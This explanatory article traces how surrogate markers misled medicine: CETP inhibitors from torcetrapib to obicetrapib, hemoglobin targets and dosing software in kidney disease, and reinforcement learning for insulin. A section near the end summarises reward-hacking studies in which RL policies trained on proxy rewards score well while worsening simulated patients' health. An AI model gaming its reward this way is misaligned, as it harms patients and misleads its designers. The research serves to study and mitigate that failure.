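Torcetrapib blocks cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol from HDL to other lipoproteins, so more cholesterol stays in HDL and less reaches LDL. People with a defective CETP gene have high HDL, which had encouraged researchers, but the evidence that the defect protected their hearts was weak. *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) describes a study of Japanese-American men in which those with the defect had more coronary disease despite their higher HDL. The study's senior author, Alan Tall of Columbia University, told Honey that further genetic studies had found no clear effect in either direction.

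The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to take either torcetrapib plus the statin atorvastatin or atorvastatin alone. On December 2, 2006, Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug because the safety board had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those taking atorvastatin alone. Days earlier, the company's chief executive had told investors that torcetrapib would be "one of the most important compounds of our generation". Daniel Rader, a cardiovascular specialist who had worked on the drug's first published study, said there had been legitimate doubts about whether it would help, but he had not expected it to increase deaths.

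After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% from their starting levels in patients taking torcetrapib. Their hazard ratio was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) for major cardiovascular events and 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) for death from any cause. In the final count, 93 patients in the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 59 in the control group. That is one extra death for about every 220 patients given the drug, over a median follow-up of 18 months.

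Judging by the changes in cholesterol, torcetrapib should have had a large benefit. HDL rose by about 35 mg/dL from a starting level of about 49. The old cohort studies linked each extra 1 mg/dL to 2% less coronary disease, so a rise of that size would imply half as much disease. The fall in LDL alone, from about 80 mg/dL to about 60, should have prevented roughly 12% of vascular events, based on the statin evidence. That implies a hazard ratio of 0.88, but the actual ratio was 1.25, so something else about torcetrapib must have raised the rate of events by about 40%.

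### Blood pressure and aldosterone

Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. It also raised aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium and acid. As expected, patients' blood had more sodium, less potassium and more bicarbonate. These effects have no obvious connection to changing how cholesterol moves between lipoproteins.

Animal experiments strengthened the case for an off-target effect. In 2008, researchers at Merck reported that torcetrapib raised blood pressure in mice, which have no CETP, and made isolated adrenal cells release aldosterone. Merck was developing a rival CETP inhibitor and had a commercial reason to want the problem to be specific to torcetrapib, but the rise in blood pressure in mice could not have come from blocking CETP.

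Higher blood pressure explains only part of the harm. In trials of blood-pressure drugs, lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg prevents about 10% of major cardiovascular events. If the same relationship holds for increases, a rise of 5.4 mm Hg would add about 12%, which is half of the excess in ILLUMINATE. If the fall in LDL prevented some events, the harm to be explained is larger and blood pressure accounts for less than half of it. Higher blood pressure cannot account for a 58% rise in deaths. More than half of the extra deaths were from noncardiovascular causes, including infections and cancer. Excess aldosterone may harm the heart in other ways, but it doesn't readily explain deaths from infection.

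The investigators also looked back at patients on torcetrapib and found a higher risk of death among those whose potassium fell, or bicarbonate rose, by more than the median. This fits the aldosterone theory, but patients who were already ill or taking diuretics may have been more likely both to have these changes and to die. The investigators concluded that they had evidence of an off-target effect but could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Distinguishing between these two explanations required testing other drugs that blocked CETP without raising aldosterone.

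### Dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib

Three companies went on to run such trials, enrolling more than 58,000 patients in total. For the later drugs, the marker changes in the table are approximate because the trials reported them differently.

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL | LDL | Systolic pressure | Main outcome, hazard or rate ratio | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE (2007) | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | +5.4 mm Hg | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) | 58% higher |
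| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES (2012) | 15,871 | +30% | little change | +0.6 mm Hg | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) | no increase |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE (2017) | 12,092 | +130% | −31% | +1 mm Hg | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) | no increase |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL (2017) | 30,449 | +104% | −17% | +0.7 mm Hg | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) | no increase |

There were no extra deaths in the later trials, which is the best evidence that torcetrapib's harm was off-target. If blocking CETP were lethal, evacetrapib and anacetrapib should have been at least as dangerous, since both raised HDL more than torcetrapib did.

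Dalcetrapib came closest to a pure test of raising HDL, because it hardly changed LDL, and it did not reduce cardiovascular events. Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL by a different mechanism, also failed to reduce them in two large trials of patients on statins.

Anacetrapib did reduce coronary events, but probably not by raising HDL. In REVEAL, the drug doubled HDL and lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL (0.44 mmol/L). Evidence from statins suggests that the drop in non-HDL cholesterol alone would prevent about 10% of coronary events, close to the 9% reduction seen in the trial. Merck nevertheless decided not to seek approval. The benefit was small, and the drug accumulated in body fat and stayed there for years.

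Evacetrapib's results are hard to explain if LDL cholesterol is a reliable surrogate. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by nearly a third, which should have prevented about one event in six, but the confidence interval rules out a benefit that large. The short treatment period may be part of the reason, since patients took the drug for only about two years and statins also do less in the first year than later. The fall in LDL cholesterol may also have overstated the drug's effect. Blocking CETP reduces the cholesterol in each LDL particle, so LDL cholesterol falls further than the number of particles. Evacetrapib reduced apolipoprotein B, a protein that occurs once on each particle, by only about 15%. If the particles do the damage, the same fall in LDL cholesterol prevents fewer events with a CETP inhibitor than with a statin, even if the drug has no side effects.

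### Obicetrapib

Obicetrapib was nearly abandoned like the other CETP inhibitors. According to European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure*, Amgen bought the drug from a Dutch fund in 2015 and dropped it two years later, and the fund bought it back in 2020 and built NewAmsterdam Pharma around it. The company now presents obicetrapib mainly as a way to lower LDL.

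Obicetrapib's largest completed trial, BROADWAY, treated 2,530 patients for a year. Slides from NewAmsterdam Pharma (2025) report that LDL fell 32.6% relative to placebo after 12 weeks, while average systolic pressure changed by no more than 0.3 mm Hg in either group. Cardiovascular events occurred in 4.2% of patients on obicetrapib and 5.2% on placebo. The company describes this as a 21% reduction, but it is based on about 115 events, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio is roughly 0.54 to 1.15. NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) pools BROADWAY with another trial, BROOKLYN, which adds only 354 patients, too few to narrow the interval much.

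The outcome trial, PREVAIL, has enrolled 9,541 patients with cardiovascular disease and has no reported results yet. On November 4, 2026, NewAmsterdam Pharma said it expected enough events for an interim analysis by the end of the year and the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial does not stop early, it will run to the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*.

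The company originally designed PREVAIL to detect a 20% reduction in events and later expanded it to detect 15%, which raises the number of events needed for 80% power from about 630 to nearly 1,200. It also broadened the main outcome to include all procedures to reopen arteries, not only urgent ones. This supplies more events, but planned procedures depend partly on a doctor's judgment and matter less to patients than a heart attack. As a safeguard, a positive interim result must also hold when only cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes are counted. The chief executive has called it encouraging that PREVAIL's event rate tracks BROADWAY's, but the company sees only the combined rate for both groups, so it cannot tell whether patients on the drug are doing better.

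European regulators approved the drug before the result was available, with their expert committee recommending approval in July 2026 and the European Commission granting it in September. It was the first approval of a CETP inhibitor anywhere. The only benefit stated in the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) is a change in the marker, lower LDL cholesterol. The summary also lists hypertension among the most common side effects, which deserves attention in this class of drug even though average blood pressure barely changed in BROADWAY. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, reports that the approval requires the final PREVAIL results. Britain authorized the drug on November 26, according to PharmaShots.

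The evidence behind the approval is stronger than it ever was for torcetrapib. LDL is a cause of heart disease, obicetrapib has not shown torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, and another CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, has prevented heart attacks. But torcetrapib also lowered LDL by a quarter, and evacetrapib lowered it by nearly a third without preventing cardiovascular events. Until the PREVAIL results are available, a patient who needs more than a statin has good reason to try ezetimibe or a PCSK9 inhibitor first, since both lower LDL and have reduced heart attacks in outcome trials.

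## Hemoglobin targets in kidney disease and the software that doses to them

Doctors who treat kidney disease once tried to raise hemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, to a normal level, much as ACCORD's doctors aimed for normal blood glucose. Three large trials found that this did not prevent deaths or heart disease, and each found some kind of harm. Dialysis clinics now aim for a lower level, and some use software to choose doses of the drugs that raise hemoglobin.

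### The case for a normal level

Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys release too little, which causes anemia, a shortage of red blood cells that leaves patients tired and short of breath. *Anemia of chronic kidney disease* reports that anemia affects over 90% of patients who need treatment to replace their kidney function. Most of these patients receive hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood several times a week.

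In 1989 the FDA approved epoetin alfa, a manufactured form of the hormone, to raise the red-cell level and reduce the need for blood transfusions. A related drug, darbepoetin alfa, followed in 2001. Both are erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs). *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents* points out that nobody ever established the best hemoglobin target. A healthy adult has roughly 14 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter of blood (g/dL). Some trials instead use the hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy, which is about three times the hemoglobin figure.

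People with severe anemia needed fewer transfusions and reported a better quality of life when their anemia was partly corrected. In observational studies, kidney patients with lower hemoglobin also had more heart disease and more deaths. A plausible explanation was that the heart has to pump harder when blood carries less oxygen, and its muscle thickens. *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia* describes it as intuitive that if partly correcting anemia helps, fully correcting it should help more.

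Guidelines moved toward higher hemoglobin targets. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) describes how a National Kidney Foundation panel recommended 11 to 12 g/dL in 2000 and later raised the upper limit to 13, citing a possible gain in quality of life. *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) reports that investigators were so confident in the drugs that they considered placebo groups unnecessary or even unethical. Some cardiologists had said the same about trials of antiarrhythmic drugs before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

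### The Normal Hematocrit trial

The first large test was in hemodialysis patients who also had heart failure or ischemic heart disease. In *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values in Patients*, Besarab, Bolton and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 618 patients to a normal hematocrit of 42% and 615 to a hematocrit of 30%. After 29 months, 183 patients in the normal-hematocrit group had died, compared with 150 in the other group, or one extra death for every 19 patients assigned to the normal hematocrit. The investigators stopped the trial. They reported a risk ratio of 1.3 for the main outcome, death or a first nonfatal heart attack, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9.

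That interval includes 1, and eight years later Singh and colleagues still described the increase as not significant. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared the 1998 paper with the trial report that the FDA had held since 1996 and found a clearer result. Investigators who check their data repeatedly during a trial are more likely to mistake a random difference for a real one, so they use a stricter standard for stopping early. The paper gave an interval widened for this reason but did not mention that it was equivalent to an unadjusted interval of about 99.9%. With the usual 95% interval, the risk ratio was 1.28 (1.06 to 1.56) for the main outcome and 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54) for death. The higher target also increased hospital stays and blood clots.

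The 1998 paper also reported better physical functioning in patients who achieved higher hematocrits. But when Coyne compared the groups as randomized, physical functioning was no better with the higher target (p = 0.88). The UK Renal Association's anemia guideline nevertheless credits the trial with an improvement in quality of life. The stricter interval was reasonable for deciding whether to stop the trial, and trials that stop early can exaggerate an effect. But doctors choosing a target also needed to see the ordinary interval and the randomized comparison.

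### CHOIR and TREAT

Singh and colleagues' trial, CHOIR, enrolled 1,432 people with kidney disease who did not yet need dialysis. All were assigned to take epoetin, with a final hemoglobin target of 13.5 g/dL in one group and 11.3 in the other. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high-target group and 97 in the low-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized with heart failure (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% CI 1.03 to 1.74). That is one extra patient with such an event for every 25 treated to the higher target. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups. The high-target group received nearly twice the dose, 11,215 units a week against 6,276, but averaged only 12.6 g/dL.

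CHOIR had weaknesses. Doctors and patients knew the assigned target, and 38% of patients left early without having an event. More patients in the high-target group had a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery. The safety board stopped the trial early, after calculating that the chance of eventually showing a benefit was below 5%. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports that CREATE, a smaller European trial, found no significant difference in cardiovascular events, with 58 events in the group aiming for normal hemoglobin and 47 in the other. CREATE's patients did report feeling better with the higher target. *Reporting of patient-reported outcomes (PROs) in randomized controlled trials of anemia treatments* notes that they improved more in every area of a standard questionnaire after one year, but only in general health and vitality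 after two.

TREAT, run by Pfeffer and colleagues, finally included a placebo group. It enrolled 4,038 people with type 2 diabetes, kidney disease and anemia who were not on dialysis. Half took darbepoetin with a hemoglobin target of about 13 g/dL. The others took a placebo and received darbepoetin only if their hemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL, which happened at least once in 46% of them. Median hemoglobin during treatment was 12.5 g/dL on darbepoetin and 10.6 g/dL on placebo. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking the drug.

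After a median of 29 months, 632 patients on darbepoetin and 602 on placebo had died or had a cardiovascular event (hazard ratio 1.05, 0.94 to 1.17). Kidney failure was equally common in both groups. But 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.92, 1.38 to 2.68). Median systolic blood pressure was 134 mm Hg in both groups, so it does not explain the difference in strokes. Among patients with a history of cancer, 14 of the 188 on darbepoetin died of cancer, compared with one of the 160 on placebo.

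For every 1,000 patients treated with darbepoetin, about 97 fewer had a transfusion and about 52 more were noticeably less fatigued after 25 weeks, but 24 more had a stroke. Patients hoping for a kidney transplant may have a strong reason to avoid transfusions, which can make the immune system more likely to reject a donor kidney. Pfeffer and colleagues thought the risk would outweigh the benefit for many patients, and the American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events With Aranesp Therapy* (2010) argues against routine use in patients like these.

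After CHOIR's results came out, some people called for TREAT to be stopped as well. TREAT's safety committee let the trial continue because it had already recorded more cardiovascular events than CHOIR. CHOIR had only 12 strokes in each group, so it showed no sign of the doubled stroke rate that TREAT later found.

### Why patients with higher hemoglobin did better

Within each group of the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients with higher hematocrits were less likely to die. Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* puts the difference at about 30% for every 10 points of hematocrit. If this were the effect of treatment, the 12-point gap between the targets should have multiplied the risk of death by

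0.70^1.2 ≈ 0.65

and the normal-hematocrit group should have had about 98 deaths. It had 183. The later trials did not contradict the pattern within groups. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) notes that none of the randomized trials had linked higher achieved hemoglobin to higher mortality within a group.

Both findings can be true because hemoglobin depends on the dose and on how well the bone marrow responds to it. Inflammation, iron deficiency and malnutrition weaken the response and are also signs of a sicker patient. A patient whose hemoglobin rises easily is therefore likely to live longer at any target, like the CAST patients whose irregular heartbeats were easy to suppress. Raising the target leads doctors to prescribe more of the drug without treating the inflammation.

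Suppose a trial has equal numbers of healthier and sicker patients, all starting with a hemoglobin of 10 g/dL. The healthier ones need 2,000 units of epoetin a week for each extra g/dL and have a 4% risk of dying. The sicker ones need 8,000 units and have a 12% risk. Suppose also that every 10,000 units a week adds one percentage point to the risk of death, and that doctors cannot exceed 20,000 units, the limit in Singh and colleagues' protocol.

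| Patient | Target | Weekly dose | Hemoglobin reached | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier | 11.3 g/dL | 2,600 units | 11.3 g/dL | 4.3% |
| Healthier | 13.5 g/dL | 7,000 units | 13.5 g/dL | 4.7% |
| Sicker | 11.3 g/dL | 10,400 units | 11.3 g/dL | 13.0% |
| Sicker | 13.5 g/dL | 20,000 units | 12.5 g/dL | 14.0% |

Among patients given the higher target, those who reach 13.5 g/dL die much less often than those who reach only 12.5 g/dL, but every patient would have been safer with the lower target. The sicker patients also receive the largest dose increases, which is the problem Boyko suspected in ACCORD.

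The example assumes that the dose causes the harm, which nobody has proved. More red cells make blood thicker, so the higher hemoglobin could be dangerous in itself. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, the higher-target group also received intravenous iron more often, and dialysis cleaned their blood less effectively. Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk*, cite a pooled analysis that linked high ESA doses to strokes, clots and deaths regardless of the hemoglobin level patients reached. But sicker patients need higher doses, so this evidence has the same weakness as the comparison of patients with high and low hemoglobin. A 2025 abstract listed by Stanford Health Care still describes the question as open.

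A trial could settle the question by assigning patients to different doses instead of different hemoglobin targets. *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia* reports an attempt at such a trial and concludes that hemoglobin targets may now be too entrenched in practice for one to be possible.

### The Anemia Control Model

Keeping hemoglobin within even a moderate range is difficult. Red cells live for months, so today's reading partly reflects doses given months earlier. A doctor who raises the dose after a low reading may find hemoglobin too high two months later, then cut the dose and cause another fall. Garbelli and colleagues report that only 45 to 65% of hemodialysis patients consistently stay within the target range.

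Fresenius Medical Care, a company that runs dialysis clinics, developed the Anemia Control Model (ACM) to help with dosing. More than 100 centers have used it since 2013, according to *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*. Each month the software takes in a patient's recent hemoglobin readings, drug doses, iron levels, signs of inflammation and dialysis details. A neural network, a type of statistical model fitted to past patients' records, predicts how hemoglobin would respond to various doses of ESA and iron. *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin* (Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues, 2016) explains that planning treatment requires a forecast about three months ahead.

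A second part of the software scores each simulated dose and recommends the one with the highest score, which the doctor can accept or reject. In simplified form:

score = value of the predicted hemoglobin − penalty for the amount of drug

The software's developers based the first term of its score on a hemoglobin target chosen in advance. The score, a reward of the kind used in reinforcement learning, does not count strokes or deaths. The neural network can learn from patient records how much darbepoetin will bring a patient's hemoglobin to 11 g/dL, but people have to decide whether 11 is a good level.

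In an observational study of 752 patients at three clinics in different countries, Barbieri, Molina and colleagues (2016) compared a year of ordinary care with the next year, when care was ACM-guided. The share of hemoglobin readings on target rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, and the median darbepoetin dose fell by 27%, from 0.63 to 0.46 micrograms per kilogram a month. Readings also varied less within patients, with the standard deviation falling from 0.95 to 0.83 g/dL.

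If hemoglobin readings follow a bell curve centered on 11 g/dL, a range of 10 to 12 contains 71% of them at the old standard deviation and 77% at the new one. The improvement is therefore about what steadier hemoglobin alone would produce. But the study had no comparison group during the second year, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. When doctors followed the software's advice, 83.2% of readings were on target, but the doctors may have followed it more readily for patients who were easy to treat.

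### Hospital stays and deaths

Garbelli and colleagues, who all worked for Fresenius, later studied hospital stays and deaths at its European clinics. They matched about 1,950 patients whose doctors had usually followed the ACM with the same number at clinics that did not use it. The ACM patients had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patients a year, compared with 86.7 in the other group. Their death rate was not significantly different (hazard ratio 0.93, p = 0.51). With 385 deaths, the study could reliably detect only a difference in death rates of about 25% or more.

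The lower rate of hospital stays is encouraging, but the software may not be the cause. About 75% of the matched ACM patients received hemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis that removes more waste, compared with about 20% of the others. The researchers could not adjust for this because the clinics that used the ACM were largely the ones that used hemodiafiltration. The ACM patients' dialysis also cleaned the blood more thoroughly, and more of them had a fistula, the safest connection to the machine. However, they were four years older on average, which should have led to more hospital stays. After the researchers adjusted for how well dialysis cleaned the blood, admissions were still 12% lower.

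ANEMEX, a British trial of the ACM, was planned to last 17 months (Health Research Authority, *VEN-DEV-401*) but ran for only five, until May 2019, with 88 participants listed (BiotechHunter, *Artificial Intelligence for Optimal Anemia Management in End-stage Renal Disease*). The sponsor stopped it because standard practice at the site caused "unforeseen issues" for the software, according to Trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence for Optimal Anemia Management in End-stage Renal Disease* (2017). At the death rate in Garbelli and colleagues' study, about nine of 88 patients would have died each year, so the trial could not have shown whether the software saves lives.

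Researchers have tested other dosing software in small randomized trials. One program combines a mathematical model of red-cell production with a controller that calculates the dose needed to reach a target hemoglobin level. The target was 10.5 g/dL, according to Syfrah's registry entry. In *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, patients dosed with the program had more readings within range and less variation than patients given ordinary care. They also used less of the drug, although the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for body weight. A trial of another program at the University of Louisville, listed by Trials.co, enrolled 62 patients and also measured how stable their hemoglobin was.

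These trials are good evidence that software can control hemoglobin, but none was large enough to measure an effect on deaths. *Transforming nephrology* describes the ACM's lower rate of hospital stays as an observational finding. It also says there were no reported safety concerns over ten years, which is weak reassurance. In TREAT, there was one extra stroke for every 42 patients over 29 months, in people already prone to strokes, and a single clinic would have had little chance of noticing an increase of that size. No published randomized trial appears to have established whether dosing software reduces hospital stays or deaths.

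### Where the target range comes from

Current guidelines usually recommend a hemoglobin of 10 to 12 g/dL for patients on ESAs. *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Assisted Platform to Assess Optimal Dosing* (2021) traces this range to the large randomized trials that found more blood clots in patients treated to normal hemoglobin. In ordinary clinic records like the software's own data, patients with higher hemoglobin tend to be healthier, as they were in the Normal Hematocrit trial. A developer who used those records to find the hemoglobin level with the best survival, without correcting for this, would probably have set the target too high.

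Suppose a clinic had installed the ACM in 2005 with a target of 13.5 g/dL. More patients would have reached that level, their readings would have been steadier, and the clinic might have used less drug than doctors needed to reach the same target. The software would have been a success by the measures in the 2016 study. But the higher target could still have caused more strokes or deaths than ordinary care with a target of 11, and none of those measures would have shown it.

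Other designs also depend on human judgment. Researchers in Japan trained a system on the dosing decisions of experienced doctors, and HealthExec's *AI guides therapeutic decisions for dialysis patients* reports that it agreed with doctors' actual decisions in up to 87% of cases. If those doctors had aimed for hemoglobin levels that were too high, a system that copied them well would have done the same. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, by Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, describes a language-model tool that follows a written anemia protocol. Following the protocol strictly prevents some dosing errors, but it cannot correct a protocol that sets the wrong target.

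The outcome trials support the upper limit of the range better than they support precise control within it. They did not compare 10.5 g/dL with 11.5, or steady hemoglobin with hemoglobin that drifts between the two. Garbelli and colleagues acknowledge that studies of whether fluctuations are linked to deaths have had mixed results. The share of readings in range is therefore a surrogate endpoint, and researchers have not shown that raising it helps patients. If high doses turn out to cause the harm, the software may be more useful for reducing the dose.

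A randomized trial large enough to detect a 10% reduction in deaths is feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would need about 2,800 deaths. At the death rate in Garbelli and colleagues' study, investigators would have to follow about 29,000 patients for a year, or more patients if they randomized whole clinics. Fresenius had more than 20,000 eligible patients in that study alone.

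## Reinforcement learning for insulin and sepsis treatment

Fresenius's anemia software predicts the effect of each dose and recommends the one that scores best against a target. Reinforcement learning trains a program to make the series of decisions that earns the highest total score over a whole course of treatment. Researchers have applied it to insulin dosing, where the score usually comes from glucose readings, and to sepsis treatment, where it can include whether the patient survives. Rewarding survival avoids relying on a marker, but a program trained on hospital records can still learn the wrong treatment.

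### State, action, reward and policy

*An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a fairly typical insulin system. The program, or agent, treats 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, in an FDA-approved simulator. The state is the information the agent has when it decides, here the patient's glucose and the insulin still acting in the body. The action is a choice of zero to five doses of insulin. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. It is −100 if glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 200, which also ends the run, and −1 if glucose is below 100 and not clearly rising, or above 150 and still climbing. Excessive insulin lowers the reward further. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state, such as two doses when glucose is 160 and rising.

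The agent starts with a poor policy, tries different doses and changes the policy to increase its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ (the discount factor) a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the agent acts every five minutes, a penalty one day away counts only 6% as much as an immediate one. Damage to the eyes or kidneys takes years, so it would have practically no weight even if the simulator included it. The agent protects these organs only if the glucose range its designers chose does so.

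The size of each penalty is a medical judgment too. This system penalizes a reading of 69 as much as a reading of 201, although low glucose is usually the more urgent danger. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that designers would ideally rule out hypoglycemia and then minimize the time with high glucose. But no practical treatment prevents hypoglycemia completely, so they must decide how much more high glucose to accept to get fewer low readings. The agent can find good doses once it is given that trade-off, but it cannot work out the trade-off from glucose data.

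### Insulin costs and health risk in simulated patients

Two studies used a glucose simulator to examine reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward used in training but badly on what its designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the training reward, or proxy, was a standard risk score that uses glucose readings to estimate danger, particularly from hypoglycemia. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, because a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest plan to the safest.

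Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the risk score. The larger networks reduced risk further, but they gave more insulin and their treatment cost more overall. The paper plots both scores but doesn't list the values. It gives prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, a policy that used ten extra units a day would have to prevent nearly one emergency visit a year to pay for itself.

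Whether this was a failure depends on the patient. A patient who can afford the insulin would probably be pleased with the larger network. The experiment is stronger evidence for the claim that patients can disagree about the goal than for the claim that optimizing a health marker damages health.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across four simulations, and five of them led to lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew, but in the glucose simulation it fell gradually. They also proposed detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They tested these only on traffic and pandemic simulations, where each detector performed near or below chance on at least one task.

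*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the patient's health risk as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. Training started from a base policy that imitated a conventional insulin controller. Under that policy, the proxy and the true reward were correlated, so the proxy looked reasonable. Training on the proxy then produced a policy that saved on insulin but let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The paper plots the proxy scores and reports the true rewards as medians over five training runs.

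| Policy | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for acting differently from the base policy | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for putting patients in different states | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Health risk was about eight times as high with the proxy-trained policy as with the base policy. Penalizing unusual actions brought the risk back to about the base policy's level, but no setting did better than the base policy. One reason is that a policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looks normal, while the shortfall builds up over hours. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how much time patients spend in each state, and what the policy does there:

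score = proxy reward − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ(p² ÷ q) − 1

Here p is the share of time that the new policy spends in a given state taking a given action, q is the base policy's share, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two states and the base policy leaves glucose dangerously high 1% of the time. The √χ² is 0.10 for a new policy that does so 2% of the time and 4.9 for one that does so 50% of the time. The penalty is therefore mild for small departures and severe for a policy that keeps patients in a condition the base policy rarely allowed.

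At the best penalty strength, this method achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. However, it beat the base policy at only three of the seven strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and they identified the best one by looking at the true reward, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do. Their theory offers a formula for the penalty strength, λ, but it requires the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. In medicine this would mean knowing how well a marker tracks the outcome in patients who receive ordinary care. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same simulation to study correcting the reward function itself.

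Laidlaw and colleagues' true reward is a formula applied to glucose, so a drug regulator would call it a surrogate. A policy could score perfectly on it and still harm patients in ways the simulator leaves out. In ACCORD, doctors lowered patients' glucose and more of them died. The failure in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is also cruder than those in the drug trials. Nobody would mistake a low insulin bill for evidence of good health, whereas cardiologists had serious reasons to think that suppressing premature beats would help patients.

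### RL-DITR in hospital patients

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes who had received insulin in hospitals in Shanghai, then tried it with real patients. One part, the patient model, learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to treatment. The other, the policy, learned from these predictions instead of from patients.

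The reward was based on glucose. Treatments with a higher estimated reward were associated with more readings between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL). The correlation was 0.80 in the development data and 0.73 in external data. The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, about a third of the width of that range. A policy that relied too heavily on such predictions could choose dangerous doses, so Wang and colleagues also trained it to imitate doctors' prescriptions.

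They then asked an expert panel to choose doses for 40 patients and compared the system with 15 doctors. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. This suggests that the system avoids reckless doses, but it measures agreement with experts rather than benefit to patients.

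The trial that followed had 16 patients, lasted five days and had no comparison group. Doctors could reject the system's advice but accepted 90% of it. The main endpoint was average daily glucose, which fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL). The time patients spent within the target range rose from 61% to 86%, while the time below it stayed at about 1%. These patients were in the hospital to get their glucose under control and were eating hospital meals, so their readings might well have improved under ordinary care.

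None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycemia, which is a clinical outcome and not just a low glucose reading. With so few patients, however, the true risk could still be as high as 17%. Wang and colleagues described the study as a test of feasibility and called for a large randomized trial.

Developers have continued to score insulin systems on glucose. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a system that minimizes a penalty for high and low readings in simulated patients, with a second, more conservative policy as a safeguard. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards its agent according to a simplified model's forecast of glucose over the next two hours. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) use continuous glucose readings to balance high against low glucose.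 This balance is a sensible goal in type 1 diabetes, where patients need insulin to live and both extremes can kill within days, but glucose is a much poorer marker for heart attacks or life expectancy.

### Learning sepsis treatment from records

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Sepsis contributes to more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They must keep adjusting both as the patient's condition changes. Reinforcement learning was designed for this kind of problem.

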